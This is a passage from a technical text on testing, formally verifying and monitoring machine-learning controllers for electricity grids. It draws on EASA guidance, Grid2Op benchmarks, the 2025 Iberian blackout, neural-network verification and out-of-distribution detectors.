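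EASA asks the developer to define the ODD's parameters and their ranges, and it allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, as in the hot-weather row above. Specialists in the wider system and in the learned component then review the list for errors and omissions. The training, validation and test data must be complete, covering all parts of the ODD, and representative, with situations occurring in the right proportions. These aims can conflict: adding a thousand simulated storms makes a data set more complete but also makes storms look far more common than they are.

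During operation, the system must check that its inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution. The pandemic weekdays in PJM's territory would have passed a range check but failed a distribution check. The system must also monitor its outputs and confidence, and record the results.

If the inputs leave the ODD but remain in the operational domain, another function has to maintain the intended behaviour. If they also leave the operational domain, EASA accepts that the system can't maintain that behaviour and expects alerts and procedures to keep the operation safe.

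EASA will initially accept only applications that keep machine learning out of the most safety-critical components. It also gives developers little guidance on how to draw up an operational design domain (ODD), so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a framework. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) define the ODD through the parameters of the data, whereas makers of self-driving cars usually define it through driving scenarios. For a grid controller, a list of parameters is easier to monitor, but scenarios are more useful for testing.

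None of this is a binding rule yet. EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. In June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which now also covers reinforcement learning and systems that run with no person present, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The extension to reinforcement learning matters for grids because a policy trained this way generates its own data as it acts in the simulator, so a developer who wants to show coverage has to log the states the policy visited.

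### Building tests outside the envelope

Tests within the permitted operating conditions check whether the AI controller performs its task. The controller is not expected to choose well outside those conditions, so tests there check whether the complete system detects the problem and hands over control before any harm occurs. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish this. The tests therefore have to include the detector, the fallback controller and the communication links.

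Hazard analysis supplies the first scenarios. Engineers start with a harm, such as a damaged transformer or a town without power, and work backwards to the commands that could cause it. A switching command can be wrong, late or missing. For each case, the engineers ask which inputs, or missing inputs, could lead the controller to behave that way. Experienced operators can help, but their knowledge also has gaps. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career.

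If simulating one combination of **forced outages** takes a second, testing all 499,500 pairs of line outages on a 1,000-line grid takes about six days on one computer. Testing the 166 million triples would take more than five years, so the tester has to sample them or search for the dangerous ones.

**Unseen topologies** test whether the controller can handle new grid layouts only if engineers keep entire layouts out of training. A random split of the data doesn't do this. It puts 14:00 on a given day into the training set and 14:05 into the test set, so the controller scores well for recognising conditions it has already seen.

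A test of extreme weather has to change many inputs together. A heatwave increases demand, lowers the current that lines can safely carry, and can reduce the output of power plants. Multiplying every load by 1.2 and leaving the other inputs unchanged would make the test too easy.

**Sensor faults** need their own tests. A meter can stick at its last value, report late, or drift gradually away from the true value. Delays need particular attention in a fast control loop. The conventional controller from the earlier example becomes unstable once k · τ passes 1.57, so if it is tuned for k · τ = 1, a delay 60% longer than planned makes it unstable.

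To test for **slow drift**, the tester lowers inertia a little each simulated month, or lets load grow, and records when performance first falls and when the system first raises an alarm. The time between the two is how long the controller works badly without anyone knowing.

**Searching for the worst case** replaces random sampling with optimisation. Let z describe a disturbance, such as which lines fail and at what moment, let Z be the set of disturbances that engineers consider plausible, and let J(z) be the damage when the controller faces z. The tester looks for

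z* = the z in Z that maximises J(z)

An optimiser can do this by changing z repeatedly and keeping the changes that increase the damage. In Tjhay and colleagues' experiment, a program that had learned to falsify readings did far more damage than random faults. Z should be wide enough to include the next real disaster, but not so wide that the search returns disasters no controller could survive. Searching for the *mildest* disturbance that causes a failure is often more useful, since it shows how close the danger is to ordinary operation.

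### What Grid2Op and L2RPN test

Much of the research on learned switching policies uses Grid2Op, the simulator described earlier, and the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions built on it, which the French operator RTE started. An agent has to keep a simulated grid running while load and generation change, and the run ends early if the grid collapses. The smallest of the three grids that Dogoulis and Cordy use has 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. Their 36-substation grid adds maintenance, which takes lines out of service.

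The competitions have included conditions outside ordinary operation. One track in 2020 had an opponent that disconnected lines without warning, and another changed the share of renewable generation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* also uses Grid2Op, to test a shield that checks a policy's actions before they take effect.

Success on one grid has been a poor guide to success on others. On the smallest grid, a standard reinforcement learning policy survived 1,679 of 2,017 steps. On the largest, Dogoulis and Cordy's method survived up to 284% more steps than that standard policy. They also describe an agent, adapted from the winner of the 2023 competition, that is very strong on the grid it was built for. To use it on another grid, engineers would have to rebuild its list of actions, which would take a huge amount of computation.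 A utility therefore can't take a high L2RPN score as evidence of how an agent would perform on its own network.

The simulator also calculates only a settled state for each step, typically five minutes long, and skips whatever happens in between. It therefore doesn't model frequency, inertia, power oscillations or most protective relays, apart from a simple rule that disconnects overloaded lines. However long an agent trains in Grid2Op, it will not encounter an event that is over in half a minute.

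### The Iberian blackout as a test case

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The report does not list AI among the causes. The blackout is a useful test case because a controller trained on earlier European records would have had no example of a blackout caused by overvoltage.

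*Reactive power* flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that produces it raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Lines carrying little power produce more reactive power than they absorb, so they tend to raise the voltage.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to many interacting factors. Shortly before it, operators used an agreed procedure to damp power oscillations. This worked, but it also reduced the loading of the lines, which raised the voltage, though still within its operational range. Many renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbs 20 units at full output absorbs only 10 at half output, even if the voltage is already too high.

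Some conventional generators provided less voltage support than the rules required. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest.

At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts more across five provinces a second later. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protection systems disconnected more generators. By 12:33:19 the Iberian Peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected at 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the loss in Granada.

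The automatic defence plans disconnected customers, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. ENTSO-E found that the plans could not stop a collapse driven by overvoltage. Disconnecting customers also removes load that absorbs reactive power and leaves the lines even more lightly loaded.

ENTSO-E found that the voltage was still within its operational range just after operators damped the oscillations, so a range check on voltage would not have raised an alarm. To rule out such conditions, an envelope would have needed less obvious variables than load, weather and voltage: how many plants ran at a fixed power factor, how much reactor capacity was ready, and how far the highest permitted voltage was from the level at which generators disconnect. Spain's upper limit was 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left less room before generators would disconnect.

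The sequence would also show the limits of a controller built for overloads. In Spain, falling line loading was part of the problem, so a policy like Dogoulis and Cordy's, which acts only when a line is heavily loaded, might well have done nothing throughout. The method was designed for a different danger, and an operator who relied on it would need something else to monitor the voltage. A standard Grid2Op test wouldn't reveal this limitation, because the entire cascade fits into a single five-minute step.

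Testers learn more by varying the 28 April 2025 blackout than by only replaying it. They can change which generator disconnects first, how many reactors are available and how quickly solar output falls. They also need to keep some of these versions out of training, or the controller may learn to handle little beyond the original event.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a controller passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result at least a 5% chance satisfies

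(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p gives p ≈ 3/n. So 3,000 runs without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

Whether 0.1% is good depends on how much operating time each test represents. If each test simulates a day, the limit allows one failure every 1,000 days, or a little under three years. If each test simulates a single five-minute decision, the limit allows one every three and a half days.

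The runs also have to be independent. Simulating 30 different outages 100 times each, with slightly different meter noise, produces 3,000 runs. But if the noise hardly affects the outcome, n is closer to 30 and the limit is closer to 10%.

The rule's largest restriction is that it covers only the mix of scenarios the tester sampled. In the earlier example, one day in a thousand brings a severe storm. A controller that blacks out the grid in every storm fails on 0.1% of days, which is right at the limit, so it has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random days. A better plan is to test storms separately. After 3,000 storm runs without a failure, the failure rate in a storm is below about 0.1%, and storms then contribute less than one failure per million days. This still covers only the kinds of storm in the simulation, and the calculation leaves out anything nobody thought to include, such as an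 overvoltage cascade.

Worst-case searches don't fit the formula either, because the optimiser doesn't choose scenarios at random. A failure it finds is evidence of a weakness, but engineers can't estimate a failure rate from a search that finds none. After they retrain the controller on any failures found, they need new scenarios to test it. EASA requires separate training, validation and test data for similar reasons.

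### When the simulator is wrong

All these figures describe failures in the simulator. Let δ be the probability that a scenario ends in failure on the real grid although the simulator shows a safe outcome. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + δ

With δ at 1%, 3,000 clean runs support a limit of 1.1%, and 3 million support only about 1.0%. More computing time can't reduce δ. Engineers have to estimate it by comparing the simulator with recorded events, and the 3/n rule applies to that comparison as well. If the simulator correctly reproduces 30 independent disturbances, δ may still be almost 10%. That figure, too, applies only to disturbances like the recorded ones. Conformal methods, which set limits from past errors, can help screen controllers despite an imperfect simulator, but they also need real outcomes for comparison.

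Records of the most interesting events are often incomplete. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that investigators of the Iberian blackout couldn't fully reconstruct the oscillations that preceded it because the grid had too few phasor measurement units, which take rapid, precisely timed readings. A simulator could match the available records and still reproduce the oscillations incorrectly.

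A fast simulator that replaces the physical equations with a neural network adds another source of error. EASA describes such a surrogate as "another step away from reality" and asks developers to document both the accuracy of the original model and the extra uncertainty the surrogate adds. Such surrogates can fail, as Liu and colleagues' power flow networks did.

### From simulation to hardware

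Engineers can rely less on the simulator by replacing parts of it with real equipment, one at a time. They begin by running the controller's final software with realistic message delays and missing data. They then install that software on the computer that will run it in the field and connect the computer to a simulator that calculates the grid's response in real time. This is called *controller hardware-in-the-loop* testing. The computer receives signals as it would from a substation, and its commands change the simulated grid.

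Running the controller on its real computer and network can reveal faults that a purely software test misses. Suppose the simulator uses a delay τ of 0.5 seconds and the controller has a k of 2, so k · τ is 1 and the loop is stable. If the real computer and network take 0.8 seconds, k · τ is 1.6, and the frequency swings grow until something disconnects. In *power hardware-in-the-loop* testing, engineers also connect real equipment, such as an inverter, through an amplifier that reproduces the simulated grid's voltage, so the test includes the inverter's actual protection settings. ENTSO-E found that many generators' protection settings in Spain differed from the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs, which a simulation using correct settings would have missed.

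Hardware tests are slow because they run in real time. Running 3,000 ten-minute tests back to back takes about three weeks, and 3,000 full-day tests would take more than eight years. Engineers therefore run many scenarios in software and repeat a selection on hardware, including the worst ones the search found. When the software and hardware results disagree, engineers correct the simulator and rerun the affected software tests.

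The remaining steps take place on the real grid. In shadow operation, the controller receives live measurements and calculates commands, but nobody carries them out. This tests the sensors and software under real conditions, but not the grid's response, because the controller's decisions never affect the next measurement. Testing the response requires a trial in which the controller operates real equipment. Engineers can keep the trial small at first by limiting the controller to a few devices and a narrow range of settings. Three days of such a trial were enough to reveal that the policy at the heat-and-power plant controlled heat poorly.

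## What can be proved before the controller runs

A proof can cover every situation in a stated set, including those no engineer thought to simulate, whereas a test shows what a controller does in only one. Such proofs are possible because a trained neural network is a fixed formula with known weights. Some proofs only establish limits on the network's output. Others cover the network and the grid together, so they also require a model of how the grid responds.

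### Bounding every output

Neural-network verification takes a set of inputs and calculates limits that no output can exceed for any input in the set. Here is a network with two units and one input x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The second unit outputs zero up to x = 0.5, so f rises with x from 0 to 0.5. After that, both units rise at the same rate, so f stays at 0.5. The true range is therefore [0, 0.5].

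The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each unit separately. The first unit's output lies in [0, 1] and the second's in [0, 0.5], so the difference lies in [−0.5, 1]. This range is correct but three times too wide, because it combines the first unit's value at x = 0 with the second unit's value at x = 1. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

A mixed-integer program gives the exact range by recording whether each unit is on or off. Let z = x − 0.5 be the second unit's input, y its output, and b a variable that can only be 0 or 1. The unit obeys four constraints:

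y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.5 · b, y ≤ z + 0.5 · (1 − b)

If b = 0, the constraints force y to be 0 and x to be at most 0.5, so f = x. If b = 1, they force y to equal z and x to be at least 0.5, so f = 0.5. The exact range of f is therefore [0, 0.5]. The first unit needs no binary variable because its input is never negative.

A proof can take a long time because it must cover every combination of the neural network's units being on or off. With 150 units, there are 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵. Solvers rule out most of them in large groups, but the time needed can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

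Faster methods replace each uncertain unit with two straight lines, one above it and one below. In the example, y is at most 0.5 · x and at least α · (x − 0.5) for any α between 0 and 1. The first line gives f ≥ 0.5 · x, so f is never negative. The second gives f ≤ x − α · (x − 0.5), an upper bound whose maximum is 1 if α = 0 but 0.5 if α = 1. Choosing good slopes is therefore worth some computing time.

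The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises these slopes. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that the verifier can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. The verifier either finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. *E-Globe* (2026) speeds up the search by also looking for inputs that bring the network close to breaking its limit. The true safety margin then lies between the best proved bound and the margin at the worst input found.

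### Worst cases in optimal power flow

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) applied the mixed-integer method to neural networks that set generator outputs. It used the DC version of optimal power flow, which treats voltage magnitudes as constant and line flows as a linear function of generation and load. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

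The table compares the largest violations in 100,000 sampled cases with the largest that the program found anywhere in the input set. A node, which engineers call a bus, is a point where lines, loads or generators connect. All figures are in megawatts, averaged over five trained networks.

| Grid | Generator limits, sampled | Generator limits, worst case | Line limits, sampled | Line limits, worst case |
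|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 nodes | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 nodes | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 nodes | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 nodes | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 57-node grid, the method proved that no permitted combination of loads could make the neural network overload a line. On the 118-node grid, the worst generator violation was almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load, and the worst line violation was 32.7 times the largest in the samples. The average generator violation on test cases was only 8.2 megawatts, so someone reading an ordinary accuracy report would have seen little sign of these worst cases.

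Sampling misses these cases because the worst inputs lie at the edges of the permitted range. The 118-node grid has 99 loads, and setting each to its minimum or maximum gives about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations, far more than a hundred thousand samples can cover. Errors also accumulate at the slack generator, the one that has to make up any difference between total generation and load. It had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks.

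Some of these combinations are unrealistic. A heatwave raises demand in neighbouring towns at the same time, so one town is unlikely to be at its minimum demand while the next is at its maximum. Venzke and colleagues kept the full set in their experiments, although their method lets engineers exclude such combinations with linear constraints on the loads.

Calculating the violations on a laptop took about five minutes per network on average. Calculating how far the network's choice could be from the true optimum took 25.6 minutes on the 118-node grid and produced no exact answer within three hours on the two largest grids.

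As a shortcut, the program fixed units that were always on or always off in the samples, which removed 56.5% of the on/off variables. If one of these units could change state at an input outside the samples, the program would never examine that input. The proof is therefore sound only if separate bounds confirm that these units cannot change state anywhere in the input set.

Engineers can reduce the worst case by training on a wider range of loads than they permit in operation. For three of the grids, narrowing the permitted range to 68–92% of maximum load cut every worst-case figure by more than 80%. But this doesn't extend the proof to emergencies. Venzke and colleagues left out loads above 100% because the optimisation problem the network learns to solve then often has no solution unless the operator disconnects customers.

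### From the simplified grid to the real equations

In the full AC equations, voltages vary and power depends on their products, which makes exact proofs much harder. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an earlier attempt that could not determine the worst line violation on a 39-node grid within five hours.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) handled grids of 57 to 793 nodes by proving an upper limit on the violation instead of calculating its exact value. They use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether a violation can exceed a given figure, then raise or lower the figure and check again. If the verifier runs out of time, the lowest limit it has already proved remains valid. During training, they also calculate a looser limit that is quicker to compute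 and penalise the network for it, so the network learns to be both accurate and easier to verify.

One of the two designs predicts the voltage at every node, and the known grid equations then give all the line flows and generator outputs. Training with the penalty lowered the proved limit on voltage violations in the 793-node grid from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. On the 57-node grid, it eliminated line violations. Even 0.35 times the nominal voltage is far too high for operation, since a 400-kilovolt substation could be up to 140 kilovolts outside its permitted range.

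The actual worst case is probably below the proven bound of 0.35 times nominal. In 5,000 test samples, the improved network's largest voltage violation was 0.05 times nominal, so the true maximum lies between 0.05 and 0.35. Giraud and colleagues found that the bounds stayed large even when they shrank the input set almost to a point, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the bounds being loose. Their samples also had correlated loads, while the proof had to cover every combination of loads.

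The other design predicts only generator outputs and voltages at the generators, and a conventional solver calculates the rest. Its proved voltage violations at the generators are much smaller (at most 0.10 times nominal with the penalty). But the verifier can't analyse the solver's repeated calculations, so it proves nothing about line flows or voltages elsewhere. This design is also slower, running 40 to 140 times as fast as ordinary optimisation, compared with at least 6,780 times for the first design.

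The proofs for the voltage design cover generator limits, voltages and line flows, but not whether each load receives the power it needs. On the 793-node grid, the average match between the active power that loads needed and the power implied by the predicted voltages fell from 89.5% to 84.9% when the penalty was added. A network can therefore improve on every proved limit while getting worse at supplying customers, so an assessor should check which properties were proved before looking at the numbers.

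*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes an optimal power flow benchmark whose constraints include power balance and line, generator and voltage limits. The competition's file format doesn't support sines or cosines, so the benchmark's designers built the grid equations into the neural network. Verification tools can now handle these equations, but *E-Globe* describes the deployment of neural networks in power grids as slow.

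### One proof per grid layout

Venzke and colleagues assume a fixed grid layout, and Giraud and colleagues' voltage network uses a fixed table of the grid's electrical connections. If a line goes out of service, the same outputs produce different power flows, so the old proof no longer applies.

Engineers could repeat the proof for each layout, but a 1,000-line grid has 499,500 possible pairs of outages. If each proof takes five minutes, one computer would need more than four and a half years to cover them all. Christianson, Cui and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Reliable N – k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* that checking every combination is intractable even without such proofs. Operators therefore rely on lists of likely problem cases, which may leave out a dangerous one.

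Another approach is to include the outages in the input set. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) allows the inputs to move a distance C from a reference point, plus a further distance C_ℓ for contingency ℓ. For a first-layer unit with weights w, bias b₀ and reference input c₀, the highest possible value before activation is

u = c₀ · w + b₀ + (C + C_ℓ) · ‖w‖

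where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The lowest possible value has a minus sign before the last term. If C is 0.1 and C_ℓ is 0.3, the range is four times as wide as it would be without the outage. More units can then be either on or off, and the final bounds become looser. One proof can cover more layouts, but it may prove less about each of them.

### Proofs about how the grid moves

Limiting each output doesn't ensure that a controller is stable, because a series of permitted commands can still make the frequency swing more and more widely. In *Bridging Transient and Steady-State Performance in Voltage Control*, Feng, Cui and colleagues (2023) say that the lack of stability guarantees holds back the use of reinforcement learning on real grids.

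A **Lyapunov function** proves stability by giving each state of the system a number that works like stored energy. The number is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. For example, suppose a controller corrects the frequency deviation x at once, so that dx/dt = −k · x. With V = x²,

dV/dt = 2x · (−k · x) = −2k · x²

This is negative for any nonzero deviation and any positive k, so the frequency always settles.

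But real reserves respond after a delay τ, so dV/dt becomes −2k · x(t) · x(t − τ), which is positive whenever the deviation has changed sign within the past τ seconds. As calculated earlier, the swings grow once k · τ passes about 1.57. The first proof is mathematically correct, but its model leaves out the delay, so anyone relying on it would have approved the controller that becomes unstable when inverters replace half of the spinning machines.

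For most nonlinear systems, the proof covers only a region around the desired state. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the proved region is often smaller than the real one. A common type of Lyapunov function can describe only an ellipsoid, and a single function used for every parameter value has to allow for the worst of them. If inertia can be anywhere between 3 and 6 seconds, the proved region has to be safe at both ends. Separate functions for different ranges of inertia can cover more states, but engineers then have to prove that switching between them is also safe.

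A **barrier function** B proves that a system never enters an unsafe state, even if it doesn't settle. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) require B to be at least zero in all starting states and negative in all unsafe ones. As the system runs, B may fall only at a limited speed, and that limit shrinks to zero as B approaches zero. B therefore never becomes negative, so the system can't reach an unsafe state.

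Take a grid battery with charge level x, where 1 is full, and charging speed u, so that dx/dt = u. With B = 1 − x, one version of the condition is

u ≤ γ · (1 − x)

If γ is 2 per hour, a battery that is 90% full may charge by at most 20% of its capacity per hour, and a full battery may not charge at all. Any policy that obeys this rule provably keeps the charge level at or below 100%, as long as the measured level is correct. If the meter sticks at 90%, the rule keeps permitting 20% per hour, which fills the battery in half an hour, and it still permits charging after that.

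A **reachable set** contains every state the system could be in at a later time, given a range of starting states and disturbances. If the set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for the period of the calculation. In the example grid from the first section, losing a 1-gigawatt plant makes the frequency fall at 0.2 hertz per second, or twice as fast with half the inertia. If engineers know only that inertia is between half and all of its original value, the frequency will be 0.4 to 0.8 hertz below normal after two seconds, ignoring any response from reserves. If the grid starts disconnecting customers at 1 hertz below normal, reserves must act within 2.5 seconds to be sure of preventing it. If inertia is below the assumed range, the frequency will fall outside the calculated set.

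Calculating these sets for a nonlinear grid takes a lot of computation, and approximations make the calculated sets larger than the real ones. Suppose a program encloses the possible states in a square, and the system rotates that square by 45 degrees at each step. If the program draws a new upright square around the rotated one, the sides grow by a factor of 1.41 per step. After ten steps they are 32 times too long, although the real set has not grown. Jäger and colleagues call this the wrapping effect. More flexible shapes reduce it but take longer to compute, so engineers usually calculate tight reachable sets before operation. A fallback system can then use the stored sets to determine when to take over.

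### Checking a certificate while the system runs

For a complicated system, engineers can train a neural network to act as the Lyapunov or barrier function. This *neural certificate* proves nothing until a verifier has checked that it meets the conditions for such a function. Usually, the verifier looks for a state where the certificate fails, adds it to the training data, and searches again after the network is retrained.

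The search quickly becomes too large as the number of state variables grows. At 100 points per variable, checking two variables takes 10,000 points and checking ten takes 10²⁰. A real system visits only a tiny part of this space, so Henzinger and colleagues check the certificate only where the system could go next.

Their monitor observes the system every ε seconds. It calculates a region containing every state the system could reach in the near future, checks whether the certificate holds throughout it, and raises a warning if the check fails. To leave h seconds for a safe response, the monitor has to look 2ε + h seconds ahead: one interval for the current check, another until the next check finishes, and h for the response. If ε is 0.1 seconds and the fallback needs 2 seconds, the monitor must look 2.2 seconds ahead and finish each check within 0.1 seconds.

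The method works without access to the policy, which could help a utility whose supplier keeps the controller's code secret. It requires a reliable way to calculate where the system could go. If the grid has lost inertia and the calculation assumes the old value, the real state may leave the region before the next check. Henzinger and colleagues demonstrated the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another spacecraft, so it still needs testing to see whether it can keep up with a large power grid.

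### Screening a controller with an imperfect simulator

When the grid model is too inaccurate for a strict proof, engineers can use its past errors to get a statistical guarantee. In voltage control, they can put an interval around the simulator's voltage forecast for a scenario, based on those errors. They then widen the interval because a new controller can change the conditions in which errors occur. A scenario passes only if the whole interval stays within the voltage limits.

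As an invented example of such a screen, suppose engineers have compared the simulator with reality 99 times and ranked the errors from smallest to largest. The next real voltage will be within the 90th error of the simulator's prediction with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If that error is 0.010 of nominal voltage and the simulator predicts 1.035, the top of the interval is 1.045. The scenario passes if the upper limit is 1.05.

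A new controller may run the grid at higher voltages or switch equipment more often, and the simulator may be less accurate under those conditions. Engineers can allow for this by assuming that the new controller shifts the probability of any group of errors by at most ρ. If ρ is 5 percentage points, they have to use the 95th error instead of the 90th. If that error is 0.018, the upper end of the interval rises to 1.053 and the scenario fails. The screen might then have rejected a safe scenario, since the real voltage could still have been 1.036.

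The enlargement also has a limit. If ρ is 10 percentage points, the required coverage in this calculation rises from 90% to 100%. No finite interval is guaranteed to provide that, however many past errors are available, so the screen would have to reject every scenario. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a smaller ρ, but data from the old controller can't show whether the smaller value is justified.

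Engineers could also reweight the old data. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) notes that weighted conformal methods can handle changed inputs if the ratio of each input's new probability to its old one is known. If the controller has never run on the real grid, engineers would have to estimate that ratio from the same simulator they are trying to check.

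*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe existing policy to calculate how far a new policy may depart from it at a chosen level of risk. A utility could use this method to introduce a new controller gradually, starting close to the behaviour of its present one and collecting data as it allows larger departures. The method helps less when the grid itself changes, because the existing policy's data no longer describe it.

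### When an assumption breaks

A proof's input limits are the easiest of its assumptions to monitor. If the proof covers loads between 60% and 100% of maximum, a computer can check every load against that range before the controller acts and flag any load for which the guarantee no longer applies. Unlike a test record, the proof also covers combinations of loads that never occurred in the data, such as those on pandemic weekdays in PJM's territory, provided every load is within the proved limits.

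A change in the system's dynamics is more dangerous than an input outside its limits, because the proof can fail while every input looks normal. Engineers can include a range of inertia, delay and line properties in the model, but they have to know which quantities might change. A wider range also leads to looser bounds or a smaller safe region, sometimes so small that the controller is barely allowed to act. Each quantity assumed to be fixed needs its own check during operation, and inertia or delay may be much harder to measure than load.

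The range check also fails to detect a stuck meter, because the meter's reading is still a valid input. The proof could allow for measurement errors of a few percent, but covering any possible error would mean proving that the same command is safe in every state the system could be in when the meter gives that reading.

Even if all its assumptions hold, a proof may concern the wrong property. Zheng and colleagues point out that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. During the Iberian blackout, a proof that a controller never overloads a line would not have protected against rising voltage. The optimal power flow proofs also treat each moment separately, so two successive commands can each respect a generator's output limits but together require it to change its output faster than it can. Giraud and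 colleagues list these ramping limits as future work.

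## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Tests and proofs of a controller's behavior hold only under stated conditions, so a separate program has to check during operation whether the grid still meets them. This program, called a *detector*, scores how much the current readings differ from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can calculate the score in many ways, from simple range checks to groups of neural networks, but every method misses some unfamiliar conditions.

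### Why separate ranges aren't enough

The simplest detector stores the lowest and highest value of each reading in the training data and raises an alarm when a reading leaves its range. It needs very little computation, and an operator can see at once which reading caused the alarm. But it checks each reading separately, so it would accept the combination of high load and hot weather that the example envelope excludes.

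Tightening the ranges doesn't help much. If each of 100 independent readings is outside its range 1% of the time, at least one is outside 63% of the time, and operators would soon ignore the alarm.

### Mahalanobis distance

The electricity loads of two neighbouring towns might have a correlation of 0.9 because the same weather drives both. On a hot afternoon, both loads might be two standard deviations above their means. If one is two standard deviations above its mean and the other is two below, something odd has happened, perhaps a faulty meter or a local outage, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

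The Mahalanobis distance takes such relationships into account. Its square is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (x − μ)

where x is the list of readings, μ their means and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of readings varies together. For two standardised readings with correlation ρ, this becomes

d² = (x₁² − 2ρ · x₁ · x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For the point (2, 2), d² is (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or 4.2, and for (2, −2) it is (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or 80. If normal readings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per reading, so 99% of normal pairs score below 9.2. With 9.2 as the threshold, the detector accepts (2, 2) and flags (2, −2).

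Both points are at an ordinary squared distance of 8 from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared distance in each direction by the variance in that direction. The variance is 1.9 in the direction in which the loads rise together and 0.1 in the direction in which they diverge, so the squared Mahalanobis distances are 8/1.9 = 4.2 and 8/0.1 = 80.

The calculation takes only roughly 10,000 multiplications for 100 readings. Estimating Σ takes more effort because it contains 5,050 different numbers for 100 readings. When some readings almost duplicate each other, small errors in Σ can change the distance a lot. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for detectors, adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ to keep the calculation stable in such cases.

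The main blind spot comes from assuming that normal data form a single cluster around their mean. Suppose a line carries about 100 megawatts north by day and 100 megawatts south by night, and rarely anything in between. Its mean flow is zero, so a flow of zero gets the lowest possible score, even though at midday it could mean that the line has tripped.

### Neighbours and density

A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this problem by measuring the distance from the current readings to the closest examples in the training data. In the line example, a flow of zero is about 100 megawatts from any stored example, so it gets a high score. Engineers usually measure the distance to about the fifth-closest example so that a single bad record in the data can't make a similar bad reading look familiar.

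Kernel density estimation places a small bump over every training example and adds up their heights:

p(x) = (1 / (n · hᵈ)) · Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here n is the number of examples xᵢ, d the number of readings, K the shape of the bump and h its width. The score is −log p(x), so it is high where there are few examples. The result depends heavily on h. A width of 5 megawatts leaves the gap around zero flow empty, but a width of 100 megawatts fills it in and hides the tripped line.

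Both methods have to store the training data and, in their simplest form, compare each new set of readings with all of it. With a year of readings taken every five minutes, each check requires about 105,000 comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do easily. Getting enough data is harder, because the number of examples needed to cover the possible combinations of readings rises steeply with each additional quantity measured.

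Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft using eight readings, such as position, speed and tilt. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal landings and tested them on 20 landings for each of nine kinds of fault. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

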